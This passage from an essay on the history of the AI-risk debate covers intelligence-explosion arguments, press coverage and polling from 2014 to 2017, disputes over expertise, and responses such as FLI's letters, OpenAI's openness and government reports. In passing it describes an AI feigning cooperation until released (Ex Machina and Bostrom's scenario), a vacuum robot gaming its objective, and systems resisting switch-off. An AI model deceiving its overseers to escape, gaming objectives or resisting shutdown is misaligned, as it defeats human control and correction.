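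Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, made the fullest opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor think separate limits apply to how fast each of three stages can go: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Hospitals and banks cannot safely adopt a system just because it did well on a test, and developers need to see how it performs in real use to improve it.

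That argument is good for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, whose employees can start using a new model the day it is ready. The share of work at Anthropic led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, much faster than electricity spread. An intelligence explosion could in principle happen inside a few companies while the rest of the economy barely changed.

Their warning about tests is harder to answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real research at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the results of OpenAI's agents were also very uneven: they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75%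 of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models.

Nobody knows how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that they would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate implied a figure nearer 40 times. If Anthropic is right, chips and experiments limit research far more than a shortage of labour does.

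### How to tell the cases apart

The acceleration that METR found does not settle how recalcitrance behaves, because in almost any of the cases progress would speed up for a while when AI systems first add a lot of effort to what people are already doing. Settling it would require evidence on whether progress keeps speeding up once AI systems do nearly all the work.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the self-improvement loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thought METR's report showed the first link to be much stronger than he had believed. It also ruled out the view that labour hardly helps unless computing power grows faster too, since progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power. But a shortage of chips could still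 slow progress later, and he concluded that an explosion "could go either way". He added that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it did not keep accelerating.

A company could test this by giving AI researchers a fixed number of chips and measuring how efficiently they use them. The number has to stay fixed because extra computing power could hide a slowdown. Efficiency suits the formula because it has a natural unit. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so effort doubles. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Recalcitrance is constant if later doublings also take six months, rising in proportion to intelligence if they take one year and then two, and falling if they take three months and then six weeks.

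Even without a special experiment, the same figures would be informative if companies reported how much computing power they used and how much of the research their AI systems did. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release. If recalcitrance is falling, outsiders who waited for three published doublings would have only six weeks left before the table's formula reached infinity.

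## Press coverage, public opinion and the question of who was an expert

Hardly anyone outside AI research could judge for themselves how fast AI might improve itself, or whether a capable machine would resist being switched off, so voters, ministers and most journalists had to decide whom to believe. Between 2014 and 2017 they heard about the risk mainly from newspapers, films and a few famous people, and critics complained that the actual experts on AI were missing.

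### How the debate reached a wider audience

*Superintelligence* is a difficult book, and far more people heard about it than read it. In December 2014, Muehlhauser wrote for the World Economic Forum that the book and the comments by Musk and Hawking had "the media buzzing". The White House and a committee of the British House of Commons took up the subject later, in 2016.

Some of the press coverage began with a film. *Transcendence* prompted the article in *The Independent*, which appeared before Bostrom's book. *Ex Machina*, which opened in Britain in January 2015, was a better film and closer to what worried researchers. In it, a young programmer tests a robot called Ava, whose maker keeps her locked in a remote house. She wins the programmer's sympathy, he helps her get out, and she leaves him trapped inside. Bostrom had described much the same scenario, in which a system cooperates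 in a sealed environment until people release it. Murray Shanahan, one of the researchers on Scott Alexander's list, advised the film-makers.

In the same week, the blogger Tim Urban published the first half of a long essay on superintelligence on his site Wait But Why. He explained Bostrom's and Kurzweil's ideas in chatty English, with stick figures, and replaced the paperclip example with a machine that practises writing friendly notes by hand and kills everyone so that it can write more. Musk recommended the essay on Twitter. Urban also relabelled the survey results in Bostrom's book, calling the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI the optimistic, realistic and pessimistic dates. A reader could easily mistake 2040, the year by which the typical respondent thought there was a 50% chance, for the experts' prediction.

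In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden, who ran a small London think tank, thought that films had done the debate more harm than good. He complained that journalists kept illustrating the subject with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face, and that critics attacked the plots of films instead of what researchers had written. He blamed both for the impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered, but the 2016 survey found that experts did disagree about that. He also wrote that experts largely agreed about when human-level AI would arrive, which none of the surveys supports.

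### What happened to a mild letter

FLI invited no reporters to the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. About 70 researchers spent three days at a hotel in San Juan, and the organisers would not release a full list of names because they wanted people to speak candidly. The open letter that followed was optimistic and referred to risks only as "potential pitfalls". CNET's headline nevertheless presented it as an attempt to protect mankind from machines, and the BBC's as a pledge to rein in AI research.

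Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused both outlets of interviewing nobody who had worked on the letter and using old quotations from Musk and Hawking instead. Its own reporter phoned two people who had worked on it. Selman, the Cornell computer scientist, said that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by searching too deeply through an applicant's data. He thought "a few people" should work on superintelligence, much as a few physicists might calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence.

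After Musk announced his $10 million gift to FLI and talked about scenarios from which civilisation does not recover, Popular Science added a correction admitting that it had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence". The BBC and CNET had misdescribed the letter, but they were not far wrong about what worried some of the people behind it. FLI had written a letter that researchers with very different views could sign. Its text therefore did not convey the founders' fears, and coverage that reported only those fears would misrepresent most of the signatories.

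Coverage misreported survey figures as well as open letters. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (May 2015) made the same mistake as the Epoch Times about the 18% figure in Bostrom's survey.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

A few bad headlines are weak evidence about press coverage as a whole. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined more than three million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. Ethan Fast was at Stanford, and Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who had commissioned the AAAI panel of 2008.

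They kept only the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left a little over 8,000. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, paid 15 cents a time, then rated how closely each paragraph related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and ticked any of a list of hopes and concerns that it contained. One of the concerns was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

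Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if at least one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked the paragraphs that at least one worker had linked to military uses, about a fifth did not express that concern. Requiring two votes removed all the errors but also 41% of the genuine cases. They accepted the errors because some concerns were so rare. Workers found loss of control, for example, only 231 times in thirty years.

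Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, more than four years before Hawking and Musk warned about it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level, and worry about jobs also grew.

The tripling is probably real. If the workers' mistakes were about as common in every year, they would make the increase look smaller than it was. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where the worry grew in the same way. But an article counts even if it raises the worry only to dismiss it. One of the paper's examples is a 2009 report about Horvitz's panel, most of whose members were sceptical that people would lose control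 of AI.

The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* summarises a study of six British news outlets over eight months, which suggests why the coverage was so cheerful. Nearly 60% of the articles about AI were about new products, announcements and other company initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Musk came up in 12%. The panic that some people remember from the period was a small part of what newspapers printed.

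### The British press

Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise from around 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007.

CSER and Martin Rees dominated the British coverage for some time after 2012, when tabloids called the new institute a centre for Terminator studies. Musk's name appeared more often from 2015. Nerlich noticed that people often compared AI to a bomb. Musk had mentioned nuclear weapons, and in 2016 *The Guardian* quoted a line from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The comparison conveys the size of the danger well, but it leaves out the two things Bostrom had spent most of his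 book explaining, because a bomb has no goals and is dangerous from the day somebody builds it.

By contrast, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt pointed out in January 2015 that Ebola and HIV do enormous damage without any intelligence, and thought that simple programs could do the same if enough people relied on them. Nerlich calls his "a lone voice", though this may partly reflect her search. "Existential risk" was the institutes' own term, so a search for it will mostly find articles about the institutes and their allies, and will miss critics who never used it. Her history also places the letter against autonomous weapons at the start of 2015, but it came out in July. She appears to have confused it with FLI's other letter that year.

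### What the public thought

Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion, while pollsters asked the public directly. The Monmouth University Poll asked Americans a question about human survival in the spring of 2015 and later repeated it word for word (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). YouGov asked Americans a similar question in 2023. In Britain, YouGov ran a poll for the British Science Association, a charity. Business Insider reported the result in *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016), two days after AlphaGo first beat Lee Sedol.

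| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll, spring 2015 | 1,005 Americans, by telephone | How worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| British Science Association, March 2016 | More than 2,000 people in Britain | Whether the development of AI threatens humanity's long-term survival | 36% believed it does |
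| Monmouth University Poll, January 2023 | 805 Americans, by telephone | Same as in 2015 | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 Americans | How concerned they were that AI might cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% very or somewhat concerned |

Only the two Monmouth polls are directly comparable. The 11-point rise between them is larger than sampling error would explain. In 2023, however, respondents had just answered questions about ChatGPT and students using it to cheat, which may have made some of them gloomier.

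The 2015 poll is evidence against the view that the press frightened the public. Only 12% of Americans had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and they were about as worried as everyone else (44%, compared with 47% of those who had heard nothing). Education mattered more, with 28% of college graduates worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school. The public was also far more pessimistic than the coverage in the *New York Times*. Asked what AI would do to society, 42% expected more harm than good and 11% more good than harm. In 1987, long before Hawking and Musk spoke up, another firm had asked the same question and found that 39% expected more harm.

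The British figure needs more caution. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) complained that the association had not provided a link to the full survey. It also wrongly added the 36% who saw a threat to the 64% of Europeans who had said in an earlier poll that they viewed robots positively, and remarked that this accounted for nearly everyone. The two polls had different respondents, and somebody can like robots and still fear what they may become.

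Survey results can depend heavily on how questions are worded. International Business Times' *Rise of the Terminator* reported that 62% of Britons thought killer robots likely. The 2,000 respondents had first read that films portray intelligent robots that malfunction and kill people, and then had to say how far away such technology was. SQS, the company behind the survey, sold software testing services.

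Britons also seem to have worried most about machines they could picture. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports that a Royal Society survey found them more afraid of household robots and driverless cars than of software that helps the police or diagnoses disease. Crawford and Calo would have preferred people to worry more about the software, and the superintelligence Bostrom described did not need a body either.

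In 2026, ten years after the British Science Association's poll, King's College London asked Britons about AI. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 41% are afraid of it, and that 24% call it positive for humanity while 39% disagree. None of these questions matches the 2016 question about survival, but the questions about work are closer. In 2016, 60% expected AI and robots to lead to fewer jobs within ten years, and in 2026 about six in ten expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Opinion on jobs had barely changed, although there had been no large fall in employment in those ten years.

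### Galanos and the "expanding experts"

Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of science and technology, developed the complaint about missing experts most fully. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos traced public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and followed them into policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos called Hawking, Musk and the others "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who were speaking about another. Researchers who worked on AI were largely absent, and Galanos recommended bringing them into policymaking.

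*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis by Galanos (2023), adds that 2016 proposals to regulate AI and robots often cited Hawking by name. It also suggests that the warnings worked as advertising. Bad publicity can help sell an unfamiliar product by making people aware of it, and warning that a technology might end civilisation implies that it is powerful.

Galanos was right about who got press attention. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* took the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 in the United States, and counted how often major news outlets had mentioned them up to September 2019. More than half in each country had never been mentioned. The ten most-mentioned people received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, and there was no clear link between how often other scholars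 cited someone and how often the press mentioned them. Some journalists admitted that they reused quotations from other outlets, so a person quoted in one article was likely to be quoted in others.

"Largely absent" is too strong, though. Russell co-wrote the first of the famous warnings, in *The Independent*. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio signed the January 2015 letter. In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists Stephen Muggleton, a machine learning researcher, among the witnesses on 24 May 2016. He spoke for the AAAI, which had also sent written evidence.

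The same committee received a joint submission from FHI, CSER, FLI and another group, so the institutes did not depend on celebrities to reach politicians. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Huw Price (ROB0031)* quotes Turing's remark about machines taking control and urges Parliament not to leave the matter to another generation just because it sounds like science fiction. Whether Price, a philosopher who co-founded CSER, counts as an expert depends on what one thinks the question is.

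The famous people who warned about AI mostly repeated arguments from those who had studied the subject, though they usually left out why a machine would do harm. The complaint that they lacked expertise also applies to Zuckerberg and Pinker, who offered reassurance. Neither had done AI research, but few people criticized them for it.

### Which expertise the question needs

People who build AI systems know best what they can do and how training shapes them. MIRI would have benefited from more of that knowledge when it assumed that somebody would design advanced AI from clear principles. But builders also have their own interests. Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019, and many admitted they often had to exaggerate a little to win funding. In the Reuters Institute sample, 16% of the scholars had ties to industry, and they received 65% of the press mentions.

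Knowing how to build a system is also little help in predicting when a much better one will arrive. In the interview with Popular Science, Selman, who had worked in AI for decades, doubted that computers would become great programmers or great mathematicians. He thought there might be "fundamental barriers", but was careful to say only that it was unclear. Eleven years later computers were very good at both. Professional forecasters had no clear advantage either, so a minister could not safely defer to anyone on dates, and it was sensible to plan for a wide range of them.

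Philosophers have a third skill, which is analysing arguments. Whether a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to protect its off switch is a matter of logic that any careful reader can check. Galanos (2019) objected in a talk, *AI hype and experts*, that Bostrom's book relied on suspicious data about expertise. The book's argument does not rest on a survey, though the fault would be serious if it did. Dafoe and Russell had made this point to Etzioni three years earlier, when they wrote that the book owed its impact to its clear explanation of the problem.

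The debate also depended on premises that logic alone could not establish. LeCun replied to Russell that competent engineers would never give a powerful machine a careless objective, which is a claim about how companies behave when they are in a hurry and have competitors. People who study industrial accidents, or who have regulated aircraft and nuclear power stations, know more about this than either man did. Hardly any of them took part in the debate between 2014 and 2017, and their absence was arguably a worse gap than the shortage of AI researchers.

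In May 2023, the AI researchers Hinton and Bengio signed a short public statement on extinction. Like earlier warnings, it made headlines and then reached governments. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue*. This time nobody could object that the people giving the warning had never worked on AI. But LeCun, another AI researcher, thought they were wrong, so politicians who wanted to follow the experts still had to choose between them.

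## What should be done: research, companies and regulation

Of the proposed responses to AI risk, research was the easiest to agree on, because people could support it without taking a view on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started with research.

### Why sceptics could sign the January 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and released its open letter on 12 January. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and never mentions extinction or superintelligence. It asks for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do", a goal that nobody who builds them would oppose.

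Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the details in a longer document that accompanied the letter and shared its title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The document's technical part covered four questions about any AI system, first for the near term and then for far more capable machines.

| Question | Near-term example | Long-term version |
|---|---|---|
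| Does the system meet its specification? | Checking a driverless car's software mathematically | Checking a system that rewrites itself many times |
| Was the specification right? | A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible may dump its dirt and collect it again | Finding out whether a system's grasp of human concepts holds up in radically new situations |
| Can outsiders tamper with it? | Keeping hackers out | Building a secure container for a system that may itself behave badly |
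| Can people still correct it once it is running? | Handing control of a car back to its driver | Designing systems that do not resist being switched off |

People who cared only about driverless cars wanted answers to the same questions as people who feared superintelligence. Russell and colleagues also quoted the sceptics, citing Etzioni and Weld's 1994 warning that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe" and repeating the AAAI panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion. They did not ask for new laws or a slowdown, and they objected to people who called their agenda "anti-AI".

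"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that the chance of building human-level AI in the foreseeable future did not have to be high, "merely non-negligible", to justify long-term research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. The comparison works for a modest sum, but an insurer pays if the house burns down, whereas safety research helps only if it succeeds in time. Ng, who said he did not know how to work on the problem productively, could have accepted that the risk was non-negligible and still declined to fund the research.

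### How FLI spent the money

Musk announced his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on 15 January 2015. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would pay for technical research, and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI planned to give away $6 million in the first round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which allowed FLI to award about $7 million to 37 of them. FLI kept about $4 million for later.

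The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists projects as varied as the letter's signatories. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy run by Oxford and Cambridge. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, and Heather Roff studied how people could keep meaningful control over weapons. Dietterich wanted systems that detect situations their designers never anticipated, then act cautiously and ask for help. MIRI received a grant to work on superintelligence. About $200,000 went on teaching rationality to AI researchers and students, which a sceptic could fairly have called a strange use of a research fund.

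Two of the smaller projects FLI funded look well chosen in hindsight. Paul Christiano proposed that a machine do what its operator would have done if asked, a compromise between having a person approve every decision, which is slow, and letting the machine pursue a goal unsupervised, which is risky. He and his colleagues used a related idea in their backflip experiment two years later. Owain Evans studied how a machine could infer what people want from their choices, even when people procrastinate and act on impulse. In 2025 his group found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. FLI funded both men early, when few others would, though it cannot claim all the credit for their later work.

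Some people wanted governments to spend far more. In June 2015 Altman said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). That was about 14,000 times FLI's first round of grants and roughly 90 times US government spending on unclassified AI research that year. It is hard to know how seriously he meant the number, because he also said that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

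### DeepMind's ethics board

Research only helps if the companies building AI use it. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology, which the public learned from a leak. Three years later, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had never said who was on the board or what it discussed. The newspaper had asked repeatedly and received one answer on the record.

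A company can have good reasons to keep its discussions private. But outsiders could not tell whether this board had stopped anything or even met, so it gave them no reason to trust Google more.

DeepMind's founders also wanted to keep their work out of military hands. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, says that Hassabis sold the company on that condition, but that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a researcher at the company, tried to prevent the deal and resigned. Hassabis now wants the US government to set up a standards body for the leading laboratories, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Sellers can't easily enforce a buyer's promise once they work for the buyer, which is a good argument for having someone outside the company enforce it.

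### OpenAI and the case for many AIs

Musk and Altman did not trust Google to own the most powerful AI, so they helped found a competitor. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that the technology should belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", in an email reprinted in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit laboratory, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in commitments. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

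OpenAI's founders argued that wide access to AI would keep power from being concentrated. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and that nobody could have an "AI superpower" if everyone had AI. When Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought it would be much worse if Dr. Evil got hold of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

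The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), asked who would get to define the good outcome that OpenAI promised for everyone. He also pointed out that things can still go wrong without a profit motive.

Scott Alexander objected to OpenAI's plan to share its research in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worrying about malicious developers when they should have worried about careless ones. In his example, Dr. Good tests an AI for years before switching it on, while Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and win, so the most careless developer determines how fast AI advances.

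Alexander accepted that openness would be useful if AI improved slowly and people could control it easily, because it would stop any one owner from gaining too much power, but he expected governments to deal with a monopoly in that case as they usually do. If AI improved suddenly, he argued, giving everybody a copy would not help for long, because soon nobody would control any of the copies. If a sudden leap produced a machine that did obey its owner, a malicious owner would be a real danger, so OpenAI should not publish research that could help such a person build one. His argument is strongest for a sudden leap, which most researchers thought unlikely. He was also more confident that governments could break up a powerful AI company than the years since have justified.

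Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had already conceded much of this. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's post. Sutskever replied that if AI took off suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024). Three weeks after the launch, the founders privately regarded their openness as temporary, which the launch announcement had not suggested.

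OpenAI's announcement exists in two versions. Conn (2015) copied it for FLI in *OpenAI Announced* on the day it came out. In that copy, AI should be as broadly distributed "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's page now has only "as possible".

### Bostrom on openness and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he circulated in 2016 and published in 2017, Bostrom thought that more openness would probably do good in the short term by spreading useful software. He worried about the final stage of a race to superintelligence, when the leading team would have too small a lead to take time for caution if every team had the same algorithms.

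Suppose the last part of the safety work takes six months and cannot begin until the rest of the system is finished. A team two years ahead can stop to do it and still be ahead, but a team one month ahead would lose its lead. Similarly, if safety measures make a system run more slowly, only a team with a comfortable lead can accept the slowdown and stay ahead.

Adding competitors also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each team has a 10% chance of skipping the safety work, independently of the others, the chance that at least one skips it is 10% with one team, 41% with five and 88% with twenty.

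Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals, but was much less sure about source code. He agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, except where everything has been shared but one last insight, which a few people in a garage might then find. He doubted Altman's argument that many AIs would keep each other in check, because systems built from the same published code could all have the same fault, and because competition among many humans did little to protect the other human species that once existed.

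People who worried about AI disagreed among themselves. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that many were justifiably afraid that the power to build human-level AI and choose its values would be concentrated in a few hands.

Bostrom had also pointed out that when everyone has the same algorithms, computing power decides who leads. Computing power is expensive, and OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. As a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others, far short of the billion it had announced. Musk wanted control of a for-profit company, his co-founders refused, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI announced a capped-profit company in March 2019. By 2023 it was no longer publishing how it built its best models.

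The race that Bostrom feared happened anyway, and several companies are now close together at the front, although none publishes its best work in full. One reason, which Bostrom himself mentioned, is that researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Secrecy at one laboratory therefore slows a race less than Alexander hoped, and openness may have done less to start one. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites recent work which finds that many harms come less from openness than from how capable and widely available models are, since people also misuse closed models on a large scale.

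### The Partnership on AI

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to agree on good practice in areas such as fairness, privacy and safety. Its first chairs were Horvitz and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. The companies said they did not intend to lobby governments, and their founding principles do not mention superintelligence. Apple joined in January 2017, and FHI, Bostrom's institute, joined that May alongside civil liberties groups.

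The Partnership on AI got competitors to collaborate by asking very little of them. It could publish guidelines but could not make members follow them. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left in 2020 because it had found no sign that the partnership changed how its corporate members behaved.

### The autonomous weapons letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter of July 2015 called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. It argued mainly that they would be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need materials that are rare and hard to make, so anyone could mass-produce them and they would soon reach terrorists and dictators. Thousands of people had signed by August, according to the institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The signatories included Hassabis and LeCun.

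A person could support the ban on autonomous weapons without accepting any of Bostrom's arguments. In the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the journalist Evan Ackerman replied that no letter could stop people from building these weapons, and that armed robots might follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered that bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked reasonably well even though the technology was available.

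Countries set up a formal United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons, which first met in November 2017. The UN Secretary-General later asked for a treaty by 2026. Google's agreement with the Department of War suggests that the United States, the largest military power, is far from accepting one.

### What governments concluded

The White House and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee both published reports on 12 October 2016. The European Parliament passed its resolution in February 2017, by 396 votes to 123.

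| Body | Conclusion about long-term risk | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy | Fund basic research, watch for milestones, adapt existing safety rules |
| House of Commons committee | No specific recommendation, but scrutiny of AI should begin at once | A standing commission, which would also advise on whether to limit AI's progress |
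| European Parliament | AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term | A European agency for robotics and AI, compulsory insurance, possibly legal personhood for the most advanced robots |

White House officials expected human-level AI to be at least decades away. They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things now whether or not fears of existential risk were justified, because working on the safety and security of existing systems would prepare people for later ones. Obama, whom Musk had warned in person, was also relaxed about the risk and joked to Wired that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

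This was a sensible way to avoid an argument that nobody could settle in 2016, and it resembles what Russell and colleagues had said about research. But some policies do depend on the answer. Governments should encourage laboratories to publish everything if superintelligence poses no danger, but might want some of it kept back if Bostrom was right. Whether to slow development also depends on who was right. The officials, whose administration left office three months later, could treat the two cases alike only because nobody was yet asking them to choose. The longer they waited for milestones, the less time they would have once one arrived.

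In May 2016, Mady Delvaux, the European Parliament's rapporteur, wrote in a draft text on robotics that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and threaten people's control over their own destiny, and even the survival of the species. Parliament kept the claim about surpassing human intellect in the version it adopted, but removed the timeframe and the mention of the survival of the species. Most of the public argument was about legal personhood for robots. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed it.

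Britain's ministers did not create the standing commission. They opened a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, but did not set up an institute to test the most advanced AI models until 2023.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI brought more than a hundred people to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. FLI's staff had collected recommendations from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles, and asked the participants to comment on it in advance. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles. FLI then surveyed the participants and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

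Five concern research and thirteen concern ethics and values, including safety, privacy and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five deal with longer-term issues:

- People should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since there is no consensus.
- Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with care and resources to match.
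- People should plan for and reduce the risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to their expected impact.
- Systems that improve or copy themselves rapidly need strict safety and control measures.
- Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all of humanity, not one state or organisation.

Only the last of these mentions superintelligence by name. The list was impressive because LeCun, Musk, Hassabis and Altman could all endorse it, but the 90% rule that made this possible also removed anything that would have forced them to disagree. For example, a promise to act "in proportion to expected impact" requires almost nothing of someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but it requires someone who puts the risk at one in ten to reorganise the industry.

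Another principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but there was no penalty for breaking it. Six years later FLI itself said the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", though the heads of several had endorsed the principle.

### Musk, the governors and Zuckerberg

On 15 July 2017, Musk told US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and should be regulated early. Governments usually regulate after a disaster, as they did with cars and aircraft, but he thought that would be too late for AI. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted new ones before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that an agency should first try to understand what was happening and then write rules.

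Brooks answered within days in an interview with TechCrunch. He pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Rees did not work in AI, and asked Musk which behaviour he wanted to change. Brooks argued that a rule is pointless unless it changes something people are doing now. He added that if Musk wanted regulation, they could talk about self-driving Teslas.

Zuckerberg answered a question about Musk in a Facebook livestream on 23 July. He said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were "pretty irresponsible", because AI would soon help to diagnose diseases and prevent car crashes, and that he struggled to understand why anybody would want to slow it down. Two days later Musk tweeted that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "pretty limited".

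The insults got more attention than Zuckerberg's serious point that delaying AI could lead to deaths. Bostrom cited an estimate that 1.2 million people die on the roads each year. If a technology would halve that number, delaying it by a year would mean 600,000 more deaths. But this was a poor answer to Musk, who had not asked the governors to delay driverless cars and hoped that the cars he sold would drive themselves.

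Brooks's objection was stronger, and Musk's reply to Ducey only partly answered it. An agency that gathers information does change what companies do, because they have to tell it what they are building. Altman had suggested such reporting in 2015, years before governments required it. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2025, California required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

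### From research to bans

FLI asked for more as AI improved. In March 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk signed, and according to OpenAI he started a competing company, xAI, the same month. No leading laboratory paused. In May, a one-sentence statement on extinction made a smaller request and got more attention, partly because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In the autumn of 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. More than 134,000 people signed, compared with about 11,000 who signed the January 2015 letter.

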